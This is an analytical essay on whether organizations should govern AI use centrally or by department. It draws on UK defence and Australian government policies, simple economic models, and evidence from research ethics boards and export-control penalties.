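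### Judging in one's own favor

The main objection to departmental control is that departments will approve what suits them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may recommend a project because it helps his career or takes less work. A clinic manager who wants doctors to go home on time has a motive to count a five-second glance as a check. The choice depends partly on whether the department's bias does more damage than the center's lack of information.

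Supporters of departmental control can reply that the people closest to a harm notice it first. Ng makes a related claim about opportunities, that people closest to problems often see solutions first. The argument about harm is convincing in the clinic, where a nurse may hear from a patient that the drug list is wrong on the day it happens, while a central office might learn of it months later from an incident report, if at all. But noticing the error helps only if the nurse can get the tool stopped, and that decision may belong to the manager who has a motive to keep it. Studies of privacy staff placed in business units offer some evidence on whether having a specialist in the unit makes a difference.

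The reply is much weaker for the personnel office's ranking tool, because the people closest to that harm are the rejected applicants, who never see the ranking and do not work for the university.

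## The case for a central minimum with departmental judgment above it

Under a mixed arrangement, a central office sets a few requirements for every use of AI, departments decide most cases themselves, and the riskiest cases go to that office. A university could worry about its personnel office's ranking tool, for example, and still let the marketing team decide how to summarize its own survey. Supporters hope to use departments' knowledge of their own work while preventing their worst mistakes. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) and the Australian government have published arrangements of this kind.

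### The parts of the arrangement

The central office first writes a short list of requirements for every department. The university's list might require a register entry and a named owner for each use case, and forbid sending patient records to a vendor that trains models on them. These requirements make sense whatever work a department does. The list should not set how many summaries a clinic compares with the charts, because the right number depends on the clinic.

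The MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Each component of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and its executive board must send the ministry's second-ranking official a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The ministry considers its components, which range from the Army to an office that makes nautical charts, too varied for a single scheme, so it leaves most other roles to them.

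Staff then triage each use case. Australia's rules are in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), which covers most federal departments and agencies. They must triage a new use while they are still designing it, and document the result. The Digital Transformation Agency lists five criteria, any one of which brings a use case under the policy:

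- it could do more than insignificant harm;
- it materially influences administrative decisions that affect people or organizations;
- the public may deal with the AI, or feel significant effects from its output, without human review;
- it uses personal, sensitive or classified data;
- the Digital Transformation Agency has declared it an elevated risk.

Grammar checkers and harmless early experiments are exempt. Agencies may assess each use of a general-purpose assistant separately or treat the whole product as one use case, rated at its highest level of risk. The university should probably assess uses separately, because otherwise the marketing team would have to meet requirements meant for discharge summaries.

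The risk rating determines who approves the use. In the MOD, components handle minor and moderate ethical risks and may delegate them. Major risks go to defence-wide oversight, for example by a committee that approves investments, and critical ones go to the second-ranking official or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Australia gives the center less power. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* rules, a board or senior executive within the agency using the AI governs a high-risk use and reviews it at least once a year. That agency must report the use to the Digital Transformation Agency but does not need its approval.

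Some use cases cannot meet every requirement. The MOD allows "tailoring", in which a team that cannot comply must assess the additional risk and manage it. A formal waiver should also record who granted it, why, and when it ends. These records are useful to the center too, because a requirement that six departments ask to skip is probably badly written.

Departments also need a way to pass problems upward once a system is running. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that components manage most risks locally and that project leaders escalate the more significant ones. It recommends responsible AI officers at working level, with a clear route to the component's senior officer. If severe harm is occurring, the MOD's rules require a halt until somebody can manage the risk.

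Finally, the center needs an inventory. According to APS Academy, the Australian public service's training body, agencies must share their registers with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

### A simple model

A simple illustrative model with invented numbers can help separate the disagreements between supporters of central and departmental control. Suppose that each use case needs a certain level of safeguards, measured in points, and that the loss is the square of the gap between the level chosen and the level needed. A gap of two points then produces four times the loss of a gap of one, and the loss is the same whether the safeguards are too many or too few by a given number of points.

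If departments decide, they may share a bias *b*, such as a tendency to choose one point too few. They also make errors that vary from one department to another, with variance *s*. Their average loss is

*b*² + *s*.

If the center sets one level for everybody, it loses *v*, the variance in what departments truly need, because one level cannot suit them all. The center may also have its own bias *B*, and its errors have variance *S*. Its average loss is

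*v* + *B*² + *S*.

The center does better when its sum is smaller. Suppose *b* is 1, *s* is 2.25, *B* is 0.5 and *S* is 0.25. Departments then lose 3.25. If their needs are similar, with *v* at 1, the center loses 1.5 and should decide. If their needs differ widely, with *v* at 6.25, the center loses 6.75 and the departments should decide. The two lose the same amount when *v* is 2.75.

| Term | What it measures | The dispute it belongs to |
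|---|---|---|
| *s* | Differences between departments that their needs do not justify | Consistency |
| *b* | The error that departments share | Harm that others pay for, and capture of departmental reviewers |
| *v* | Differences in what departments truly need | Local knowledge |
| *B* | The center's own bias | Capture of central reviewers, and empire-building |
| *S* | Errors the center makes in either direction | The center's competence |

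Capture means that a reviewer comes to serve the people it reviews, or those who pay or appoint it. Empire-building means that an office grows beyond what its task needs. A captured central office would probably ask for too few safeguards and an empire-building one for too many, so *B* can move in either direction.

People who argue about consistency often mix up *s* and *v*. An auditor who finds ten departments using ten different checks cannot tell from this alone whether the departments are careless or do different work.

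### What if the center asks?

Like Oates's theorem, the model assumes that the center sets one level for everybody. If the center asked each department what it needs, it could set different levels and reduce the loss from *v*. But a department that wants fewer safeguards has a reason to understate its needs, and a center that knows this will discount what the department reports.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a superior does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for the subordinate's information and then decide, unless the conflict between their interests is large relative to the superior's uncertainty. In the simple model, this means departments should decide when *b* is small compared with the spread of their needs. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*,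 explain that this is because a small conflict distorts what the subordinate reports far more than it would distort the subordinate's own decision.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which counts against central approval for ordinary AI uses. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* provides a partial counterargument, since it finds that a veto can be better if it stops subordinates from going ahead with low-quality projects and such projects are common enough. The personnel office might drop a poorly tested ranking tool if it knew that a central reviewer would ask for the test results. This effect would justify central approval only for the kinds of use where bad proposals are likely.

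Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that Dessein's main result may fail if the manager doesn't know how far, or in which direction, the worker's interests diverge. They also tested in the laboratory what happens when the manager delegates but forbids some choices, as a central minimum does. In their game, a manager and a better-informed worker have three possible projects. Most of the time they want the same one, but sometimes the manager wants project A and the worker wants C, with B as a compromise. If their interests agree 60% of the time, the game's payoffs give the manager an average of 60 points when the worker has full freedom, 70 when project C is forbidden, and 64 when only project A is allowed. With C forbidden, the manager loses out when C is the right project for both, but avoids the worst outcome when their interests conflict.

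When managers in the experiment delegated, they set tighter limits as interests diverged. Often they preferred to keep the decision and ask workers for information. Asking worked better than the simplest theory predicts, because workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. This gives some support for consultation, but a central AI office most needs accurate reports when interests conflict, which is mainly when workers misled their managers.

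### When departments must fit together

Departments may also lose if their choices don't match, as when a clinic and a laboratory share patient data but keep incompatible access logs. Many people take this as a reason for central control. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, show that it often isn't. In their model, each of two divisions loses

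(own choice − own need)² + *δ* × (own choice − other division's choice)²,

where *δ* is the importance of coordination. Only a division's own manager knows its need, and the managers favor their own divisions to some extent.

If headquarters decides, it imposes a compromise, so each manager exaggerates their division's need. Suppose *δ* is 1, managers care only about their own divisions, and one division's need is 5 points above the average. Its manager would like headquarters to believe the need is 7.5 points above. If *δ* rises to 4, making coordination more important, the manager would like headquarters to believe it is 9 points above. Headquarters expects this exaggeration, so the reports become less informative as coordination becomes more important. If the managers decide for themselves, a greater need for coordination makes them listen to each other more and gives them less reason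 to exaggerate.

The center therefore does better only when coordination is important enough and managers are biased enough. If managers value a dollar earned by the other division at more than about 65 cents earned by their own, departmental control works better no matter how important coordination is. The paper's historical example is General Motors, where in 1923 the company's head, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee in which engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas while the division managers kept full control.

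A university could copy this with a council of departmental AI leads, who might well agree on a common format for access logs. The result is less helpful for the ranking tool, because the personnel office's error there is not a failure to match other departments. The model also has only two divisions, and forty departments would find it much harder to keep each other informed.

Splitting authority can help too. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, finds that a superior may gain by sharing control over two complementary activities, because the subordinate then communicates more openly. If the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse. Central vendor checks and a clinic's own testing are probably complements, since an AI product is of little use unless the vendor keeps data secure and the summaries are accurate.

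### What a floor adds

A minimum standard, or floor, differs from a uniform rule because departments may exceed it. Suppose the university's alumni office, finance office and clinic need safeguard levels of 3, 5 and 8, respectively. Without a central rule, they would choose 1, 5 and 7.

| Arrangement | Alumni office | Finance office | Clinic | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level needed | 3 | 5 | 8 | – |
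| Departments decide | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Uniform level of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Floor of 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Floor of 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

The uniform level harms the clinic most, because the clinic has to give up safeguards it would have chosen. The floor of 3 corrects the alumni office's level and leaves the other two offices alone. Any floor above 1 and below 5 improves on having none, so the center doesn't need to find the exact number. But a floor of 6 is worse than no floor, since it burdens two offices with safeguards they don't need and does nothing for the clinic.

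A low floor therefore reduces the losses from *b* and *s* where departments choose too little, without forcing them all to the same level. It does not help when a department with high needs makes a large mistake. If the clinic chose 4 instead of 7, it would satisfy the floor of 3 and still lose 16, so the mixed position also needs triage and central approval. If triage sent the clinic's use to a central reviewer who set the level at 7, the loss would fall back to 1.

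The squared loss also penalizes too many safeguards and too few equally, which is unrealistic when a missing safeguard can injure a patient. That is a reason to risk having too many in clinics, but not to raise the minimum for the alumni office.

### Does the floor become the ceiling?

Departments may come to treat the minimum as all that anyone expects of them. A clinic manager under pressure to save money can point out that further checks are optional. If all three offices in the example dropped to the floor of 3, the loss would be 29, much worse than having no floor. People may also resent limits. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof mention workers who punish managers for constraining them, citing a 2006 study by economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld.

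At least one Australian department exceeds the minimum. The government-wide policy allows a high-risk use if the agency governs and reviews it properly. The finance department's statement, available through ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University, rules out any use that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards. This is only one case, and the department gives up little by refusing risky uses because its staff mostly use AI for work such as summaries and meeting minutes.

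Without a minimum, departments can also be too cautious. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* describes a pilot of an AI assessment tool in 21 agencies in late 2024, when the government had no mandatory rules for individual use cases. Agencies were reluctant to try higher-risk uses, partly because they were unsure what proper governance required. The MOD similarly reports that its rules have helped teams go ahead with more confidence, though it is judging its own policy.

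The wording of the central minimum probably makes a large difference. If it says "check 20 summaries a week", a department can do that and stop. The MOD instead requires that confidence in a system be in proportion to the reliance placed on it, so a clinic that depends heavily on its summaries must do more than would be enough for an alumni newsletter. The drawback is that such a requirement is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so somebody has to judge whether each department has met it.

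### Who does the sorting?

Triage can return the most important decision to the departments, as when the personnel office labels its ranking tool "administrative support". Some US federal agencies changed AI uses from "high-impact" to "not high-impact" around a compliance deadline in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The change freed those uses from the required safeguards.

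Honest staff find the sorting difficult too. In the Australian pilot, 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as a particularly challenging section. Participants said that the officers filling it in "don't know what they don't know". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that agencies assessed 43 use cases. Of these, 22 ended at the first step as low risk and two were rated high. These numbers don't prove that agencies rated risks too low, because most agencies had chosen simple uses for the pilot.

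Part of the trouble was that officers had to rate the risk remaining after safeguards, which meant judging the safeguards as well. The Digital Transformation Agency recommended focusing on inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, and its current policy uses inherent risk to decide which cases need a board or senior executive. The MOD instead sets the level of approval by the risk that remains. The Australian rule is better on this point, because under the MOD's rule a team can avoid central review by being too optimistic about its own safeguards.

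Other rules can narrow the department's discretion further. The Government of Canada requires departments to complete its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The department supplies the facts, and the score determines the impact level. Departments can still slant their answers, but a false answer to a specific question is easier to detect than an optimistic overall rating. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires each assessment to have an assessing officer and an approving officer. A toolkit that the MOD (2024) presented to its ethics panel has projects consult specialists once the ethical risk reaches medium.

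The center can also use the register to check a sample of low ratings. Suppose departments have rated 200 uses as low risk and ten of those ratings are wrong. If the center picks 40 at random and reviews them properly, it has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. It would miss most of the others, but a department that expects random checks has more reason to be careful.

### Why minimums grow

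A short list of requirements may grow over time. After each incident, someone can propose another rule that would have prevented it, while few people try to remove old ones. Suppose the university adds ten requirements over several years, each taking two hours per use case. Each may look reasonable, but together they add 6,000 hours of work across 300 use cases.

Australia's minimum grew quickly. The first version of its policy took effect in September 2024. InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reports that agencies had 90 days to nominate accountable officials, who had to notify the center of new high-risk uses. The policy only recommended staff training. The second version, in force since December 15, 2025, made training mandatory and added a register, impact assessments and owners for individual use cases. These additions may well be justified, since the pilot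 found that existing practices were inconsistent and sometimes incomplete. But it is too early to say whether the benefits outweigh the burden, because agencies had a year to begin the assessments and have until April 30, 2027 to deal with existing uses.

AI rules also add to existing ones. The MOD's policy lists 16 related internal policies, on subjects from statistics to health and safety. It warns components against creating duplicate processes, and the Army has said that AI governance "should not be overly bureaucratic". In the Australian pilot, some agencies complained that the assessment repeated work they already did. Legal teams usually needed at least several weeks to give advice. None of the 14 assessments that went past the first stage was fully completed during the pilot.

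One remedy is to give each requirement an end date, so that the center has to justify keeping it. The MOD's commitment to review its policy at least every two years is weaker, because a review can add requirements as easily as remove them. Another remedy is to let departments meet the minimum in their own way. Australian agencies may use an internal process instead of the government's assessment tool if the process includes all the tool's provisions and gives "the same (or a higher) risk outcome". Someone has to check that the two are equivalent, but only when the process or the tool changes, whereas a duplicate form takes staff time for every use case.

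## Consistency: evidence from research ethics review

Departments that judge AI use for themselves may treat the same case differently, but the organization will rarely notice because departments seldom review the same case. Research ethics review gives some idea of how large this problem can be. When one study runs at many hospitals, each hospital's institutional review board (IRB) may have to approve the same protocol under the same federal regulation, so researchers can compare the boards' decisions. The sites' needs hardly differ, so in the simple model most of the variation between boards should be *s*, the part not justified by differences in need.

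### One study at 43 sites

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes an attempt to run one study at 43 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care for military veterans. The study tested no treatment and its risks were low. The researchers had designed it to qualify for expedited review, by one member of an ethics board instead of the full board.

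Of the 43 sites, 31 required the full board to review the study, ten gave it expedited review, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it. Two sites picked at random would have a 44% chance of having handled the study differently.

One board thought the study needed no review. Approval took from 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. The research team spent 4,680 staff hours on the process, about 109 hours per site. The total is more than two years of full-time work for one person.

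Greater safety for participants might have justified the delay, but 12 sites requested changes that would have increased their risk, and two insisted on them. This can easily happen in research without treatments. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, which describes a separate series of VA studies on depression care, explains that the risks in such research generally come from breaches of confidentiality. A signed consent form, for example, creates a record that links a person's name to the study, so a board that always asks for signatures can add a risk to a study that had almost none.

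One board reviewed the study twice and reached opposite decisions. Local conditions don't easily explain the difference, because the place was the same both times. This is only one case, but it suggests that some of the variation is noise, which might depend on who attends the meeting or reads the file first.

The VA is one organization with many local units, much like a university with many departments. The comparison is imperfect because 56% of the sites used the board of an affiliated university, so some of the variation was between separate institutions. Departments of one company share lawyers and training, and might disagree less. But every board was applying the same federal regulation, and it did little to make them agree. A central AI office should expect similar disagreement if it writes a standard such as "appropriate human oversight" and leaves each department to interpret it.

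### Milder disagreement, and delay before review

Boards sometimes agree more than they did at the VA. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a multi-site study of quality improvement through 14 boards, 13 of which reviewed it independently. Twelve boards gave it expedited review and two took it to a full meeting. By the same calculation as before, two boards picked at random would have chosen different kinds of review 26% of the time. They disagreed somewhat more about consent, which 11 of the 14 wanted documented.

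The boards in this study took 14 days on average to approve the application, but local researchers had taken 45 days on average to submit it. About three-quarters of the total wait therefore came before any board had the application. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the regulations may have caused the slow submissions. If so, the delay reflects the burden of interpretation that Kaplow attributes to standards. An AI office that measures only how long its board takes to decide would miss such delays before submission.

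The researchers in the VA depression studies also had to send more than 100 applications, amendments and renewals over time to 13 VA and university boards. Silberman and Kahn reviewed the wider evidence in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* and concluded that IRB review does impose a burden, but that nobody could validly estimate its size. They made an exception for research at many centers, where they found that review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome.

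### Do the differences reflect local values?

Defenders of local review can reply that boards ought to differ. A hospital whose patients distrust researchers might need stronger safeguards than one whose patients volunteer eagerly, and a local board is more likely than a central one to know how patients feel. In the simple model, the variation would then be part of *v*, the differences in what departments truly need, and a central board would do harm by removing it.

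The changes that boards requested provide one test of this defense. If local values were behind the disagreements, boards would probably have requested changes to the study's procedures, such as whom the researchers approached or what questions they asked. In the VA study, 76% of sites required the researchers to resubmit at least once, but only 12% required any procedural or substantive change. Most of the resubmissions were for editorial changes to the consent form.

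Of the 43 sites, 23 required the consent form to include sections that did not apply to the study, probably because boards used their own templates and asked everyone to follow them. Local values seem unlikely to explain these requirements, though they can be a reason for other wording changes, since a form that participants cannot understand does not give them a real choice.

*The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* found a similar pattern at nine sites. The researchers and the boards exchanged more than 15,000 pages, yet the essential procedures never changed substantially. The article concludes that the process had no discernible effect on the protection of participants. It also notes that no participant was harmed, but this adds little evidence because few injuries are expected in a minimal-risk study even without review.

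Differences between review boards are easier to defend when the boards are in different countries. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* compared boards' handling of an observational study of traumatic brain injury, in which many patients could not consent for themselves. It found that procedures varied across Europe and attributed this mainly to differences in national legislation, though it could not always identify the cause. Each board has to follow its own country's law, even when this makes review less consistent. Similarly, a university's hospital and its sensor laboratory may reach different decisions about the same AI assistant because the hospital must follow patient privacy law and the laboratory must follow export law. An AI office checking its departments for inconsistency should first set aside the differences that outside law requires.

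Unjustified variation also causes harm beyond delay. *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* warns that multiple reviews can lead sites to treat patients differently without any ethical reason, for instance by using different consent forms. *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* adds that such discrepancies can make data from different sites hard to compare. Similarly, if a university's ten clinics each tested the same AI summarizing tool differently, the university could not pool the results to find a rare error, even if each clinic's test was reasonable.

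On this evidence, local values explain only a small part of the variation in the United States. That favors having one body review a project that is the same everywhere. It is a weaker guide to projects that differ from place to place, because none of these comparisons covers them.

### A central board for cancer trials

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), created a central board in 2001 for large cancer trials. NIH's *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009) describes how it worked. The central board reviewed each trial in full, and at hospitals that had joined the scheme, the chair of the local board or a substitute only had to accept that review. Other hospitals put the same trial through their own full board.

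*Central Institutional Review Board (CIRB)* (Mooney, Goldberg and Wagner, 2009) describes a study, led by the health economist Todd Wagner, of whether the central review scheme saved time or money. Wagner's team surveyed research staff and boards at hospitals inside and outside the scheme about the adult cancer trial they had most recently approved, and converted the reported hours into costs using national wages. Hospitals in the scheme gave local approval about 34 days sooner, counting from the day staff began the paperwork, and had fewer very long reviews. Their research staff spent about six hours less on each initial review, and their local boards could use less expensive staff. This saved $717 per initial review, $321 from research staff and $396 from board staff. The team found no significant difference in later steps, such as amendments and annual reviews.

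In 2008 the central board cost about $160,000 a month. Hospitals in the scheme carried out about 148 initial reviews a month, so they saved about $106,000 a month, leaving a net cost of roughly $55,000.

The scheme would break even with more reviews. If each additional review saves $717 and costs the central board *c* dollars, the number of extra reviews needed each month is

55,000 ÷ (717 − *c*).

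| Central cost of each extra review (*c*) | Extra reviews needed per month |
|---|---|
| $0 | 77 |
| $200 | 107 |
| $400 | 174 |
| $600 | 471 |

The top row is probably closest to the truth, because the central board reviews a trial once, no matter how many hospitals use the result. The board completed initial reviews of only 12 trials in 2008, while hospitals were relying on its work about 148 times a month. Even so, 77 more reviews would have been an increase of about half.

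The calculation also omits the value of starting sooner. The net cost was about $372 per review, or $11 for each of the 34 days saved. If enabling a hospital to offer a cancer trial one day earlier is worth more than $11, which seems very likely, the central board was already worth its net cost in 2008. The $11 figure assumes that the scheme caused the 34-day difference.

The benefit may not have been entirely real. Hospitals chose whether to join. If those with efficient research offices were more likely to join, they might have been faster anyway, but if hospitals joined because their own boards were overloaded, the survey would understate the benefit. Respondents also estimated their own times, and only 60% of the research staff and 42% of the boards replied. NCI staff helped with the study of their own program. The result still has value, but it is safer to read it as showing that hospitals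 in the scheme were faster, not that the scheme made them faster.

NCI paid for the central board, but the hospitals kept most of the savings. A central AI office could easily face the same problem. If its reviews save ten hours in each of forty departments, its accounts will show only the reviewers' salaries, and a finance director looking for cuts may not ask the departments what they would lose.

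### The center can be slow too

The 34 days cover only the wait at the hospital. Before that, the central board had to approve the trial, which took a median of 157 days in 2007. Under the procedure at the time, a trial could not open until the central board had finished, so hospitals that used their own boards also had to wait for it.

In May 2009, NCI began running the central board's review at the same time as the other steps needed to open a trial, with deadlines agreed by the parties. The trial's lead researcher and statistician joined the board's meeting to settle questions immediately instead of by letter. According to Mooney and colleagues, the median time to central approval fell from 95.5 days in 2008 to 45 days under the new procedure. The longest of the nine new reviews took 55 days, whereas one in 2007 took 447.

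The numbers of trials are small, and the nine may have been easier than the earlier ones. But the fall of 112 days, from 157 to 45, is more than three times the 34 days associated with joining the scheme. How a board worked may have mattered more for speed than whether it was central or local. A university whose AI board takes four months could try inviting the applicant to the meeting before deciding to abolish the board.

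Boards that handle more studies do spend less on each review, as Wagner, Cruz and Chadwick (2004) found in *Economies of Scale in Institutional Review Boards*. A board needs an administrator, a records system and trained members whether it handles 50 studies a year or 500. If, for example, these fixed costs are $300,000 a year and each review adds $300, a board with 100 reviews a year spends $3,300 on each, a board with 1,000 spends $600, and a board with 2,000 spends $450. Merging small boards therefore saves much more per review than merging boards that are already large.

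For AI, this suggests that a department with five use cases a year should not run its own review board. It could share one with similar departments, which would achieve much of the saving without sending every case to headquarters.

### What happens when local review stays

A central board can reduce local work only if local reviewers stop doing that work. The National Dental Practice-Based Research Network, a group of American dental practices that do research together, has had a central board since 2014. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, which houses the board, has summarized an evaluation of the board's work through 2025. The evaluation found that the board did not shorten the time to first approval, because participating institutions still had to review the local context. The network kept this local review deliberately. Its *Single IRB & Resource Sharing* lists reducing administrative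 work and allowing for local review as the board's two aims.

The central board did make later steps easier, including amendments and continuing reviews. The cancer result was the opposite, with the savings coming at the first review. One plausible explanation is that the dental network kept a local check at the start but let the central board handle most of what followed. A university could expect a similar pattern if it centralized the approval of AI tools but let every department repeat the approval for its own staff. It would not get the tools any sooner, but it might handle the vendor's later updates with less work.

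StrokeNet, an NIH network for stroke trials, is a more detailed example of how the division of work can change. The University of Cincinnati's board has reviewed the network's trials since 2014. Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026) describe the first decade of these reviews in *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial*. They help run the network and the board, so they are judging their own work, but they are frank about several problems.

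Each site first has to sign an agreement to rely on the central board. In 2014 the first 161 sites took a median of 27 days to sign. When StrokeNet asked sites to renew in 2023, signing took more than 100 days on average, even though many sites had already joined a national standard agreement meant to simplify the process. Linke and colleagues attribute the delay to a lack of urgency and to outdated contact lists. No agreement lapsed in the meantime, so the delay did little harm, but it shows that a central arrangement requires ongoing administrative work.

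The central board also returned some decisions to the sites. At first, it had to approve every change in a site's research staff. In a sample of ten sites in one trial, such changes made up 29 of the 48 modifications it approved. The board then let the sites check most staff themselves, and approved only each site's lead researcher and anyone with a declared conflict of interest. This seems sensible, since a hospital is better placed to check whether a new nurse has the right qualifications, and a mistake there is unlikely to affect other hospitals.

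Some local boards meanwhile continued to conduct full reviews that the central board had made unnecessary. StrokeNet sent them a memorandum explaining that they remained responsible for local matters but should not review the whole protocol again. Capacity was another difficulty. A public university cannot quickly hire staff when work increases, so in 2020 the network brought in an independent board, one with no tie to the institutions doing the research, to take some of the trials. (Many independent boards are commercial, which raises questions about their owners' interests.)

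Local boards may have a good reason to repeat the work. eCFR's *Cooperative Research*, the federal regulation on research at several institutions, makes each institution responsible for protecting the people in the study, even when an outside board has approved it. Relias Media's *NCI's Central IRB saves time, money* reports that university research officials who hesitated to use the cancer board were mainly concerned about who would be liable if something went wrong.

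An organization that centralizes AI approval should expect the same behavior from its departments. If the clinic's director will take the blame for a bad summary, the director has good reason to check the tool again after the central office has approved it. The organization can avoid some of this rechecking by stating in writing which errors the central office answers for. For example, the central office might be responsible for missing a security flaw in the product, and the clinic for failing to check summaries against the charts.

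### What the rules now require

The US government nevertheless requires a single review board for much of the research it funds. In 2018, NIH began requiring one for the multi-site studies it funds. Since January 2020, federal regulation has required US institutions collaborating on federally funded research to "rely upon approval by a single IRB" for the part conducted in the United States.

Hurley's *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule* describes two general exceptions to the single-board requirement. One applies when a law, including tribal law, requires more than one board. The other applies when the federal agency behind the research decides that a single board is not appropriate. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has used the second exception for whole groups of studies. HHS's *Single IRB Exception Determinations* lists one such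 decision from November 2019 and another from October 2020 for certain research during the Covid-19 emergency. In AI governance terms, the center is granting waivers by category, which takes much less work than deciding each request separately.

Company-funded trials follow different rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates research on new drugs and medical devices, proposed a similar requirement in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022). The proposal had not taken effect by February 2026, and under the Code of Federal Regulations at that time, institutions "may" rely on another board's review. A company testing a drug at 40 hospitals without federal money can therefore use a single board for the whole trial or a separate board for each hospital.

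Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, disputes Min-Fu Tsan's view that the single-board rule has removed the delays that multiple boards used to cause. Pearce cites several studies from after 2018 in which the burden persisted, moved elsewhere or grew, partly because of duplicate local reviews. In one large multi-site study, the median time from the first planning call to central approval was 216 days.

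Pearce wants dying patients to have much more control over whether they join trials, and describes the evidence in a way that favors that view. The 216 days also include the time researchers spent preparing their application, which may have been most of the total. But Pearce is probably right on the narrower point. Tsan's position needs evidence that delays fell after the rule, not just that the rule exists. The experience of both the dental and StrokeNet boards suggests that requiring a single approval can still leave a good deal of local work.

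### Nobody has measured protection

All these studies measure time, money or agreement, not how well review boards protect people, which is the boards' purpose. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the two agencies overseeing the boards had never assessed how well board reviews protect participants. Official bodies had been recommending such an assessment since 1998.

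The agencies do inspect boards, but they check whether a board follows the regulations. When the FDA took formal action after inspections between 2010 and 2021, the most common faults included inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. A board could avoid both faults and still make bad decisions. Over the same period, HHS's research protection office inspected an average of only seven organizations a year, out of more than 1,600.

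GAO accepts that it is difficult to measure how well a board protects research participants, and researchers have no validated way to do it. A board is also only one of several safeguards, alongside the researcher, the hospital and the sponsor, so any of them may be the reason a study harms nobody. Officials once considered a national database of harmful events in research, which would have let them compare boards, but dropped the idea after critics questioned whether the data would be valid.

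Earlier researchers faced the same obstacle. Relias Media's *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability* reports that Wagner's group used indirect signs of quality, such as whether a board's administrator had a recognized professional certificate. Such signs are easy to count, but a certified administrator can work for a board that misses serious risks.

This gap most affects the comparison between central and local boards. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research in Patients* concludes that there are too few data to say which kind of board does better on quality, or even on efficiency. The cancer board could have saved its 34 days and $717 by removing useless work, useful scrutiny, or some of each.

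A single board's mistakes apply to every hospital it oversees, so consistency alone does not show that central review is better. Suppose 40 hospitals take part in a study with a serious flaw, and any board has a 10% chance of missing it. With 40 independent boards, an average of four hospitals would run the flawed study. With one board, the average is also four, but there is a 90% chance that no hospital runs the study and a 10% chance that all 40 do.

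Separate boards would be much safer if they shared their objections. About 36 of the 40 would spot the flaw, and any one of them could warn the rest. In the VA study, the boards did not share objections, and the single rejection stopped the research at only one site. Green and colleagues suggested several reforms, including central review with a right for each site to opt out, which would remove most of the duplicate work and keep a local veto. For AI, an easier version is to let every department see the objections that others have entered in the central register. If one clinic rejected a summarizing tool because it leaves out allergies, every other clinic considering the tool could then see that objection.

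GAO notes that the lack of a measure has become more serious since the single-board rule, because hospitals must now rely on outside boards whose quality they cannot assess. In response, HHS asked its advisory committee, SACHRP (2023), for advice and held public meetings, including one in October 2024 where experts discussed four possible approaches. GAO then marked its recommendation as implemented, although HHS had not adopted any new way to measure effectiveness. Two of GAO's other three recommendations, which concern inspections and the data behind them, were still open at the HHS research protection office in December 2025. The office said staff cuts had slowed its work.

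GAO lists a method that would be easy to borrow, which is to give boards a mock protocol with known ethical problems and see whether they find them. A university could write ten fictional AI use cases, some with a hidden fault such as a vendor contract that permits training on patient records, and send them to five departmental reviewers and the central board. At two hours per review, this would take 120 hours. The spread of the departments' answers would give a rough estimate of how inconsistent they are, and the number of faults each reviewer found would show whether the central board was better at catching them.

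## Errors the whole organization pays for: evidence from export controls

An entire company or university can be fined heavily and lose its right to export because one engineer made a bad export decision, even in good faith. A bad ethics review, by contrast, mainly endangers the people in one study. US export law generally allows civil penalties without proof of intent, and the government collects them from the legal entity, whichever department made the mistake. Export control is therefore a good test of the argument that the center should decide when others bear the consequences of a department's errors.

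The aerospace and defense group RTX settled a case of this kind with the State Department in August 2024. The agreement, which RTX published with its *Form 8-K* (2024), treats the company and all its divisions, subsidiaries and business units as a single party. If RTX sells a division that handles military technology, the buyer must also take on the agreement unless the department makes an exception. RTX may not recover the penalty through its government contracts or deduct it from its taxes. The department chose not to bar the company from trading in military goods, but reserved the right to do so if RTX broke the agreement or committed other violations. A bar on the whole company would also have affected divisions with clean records.

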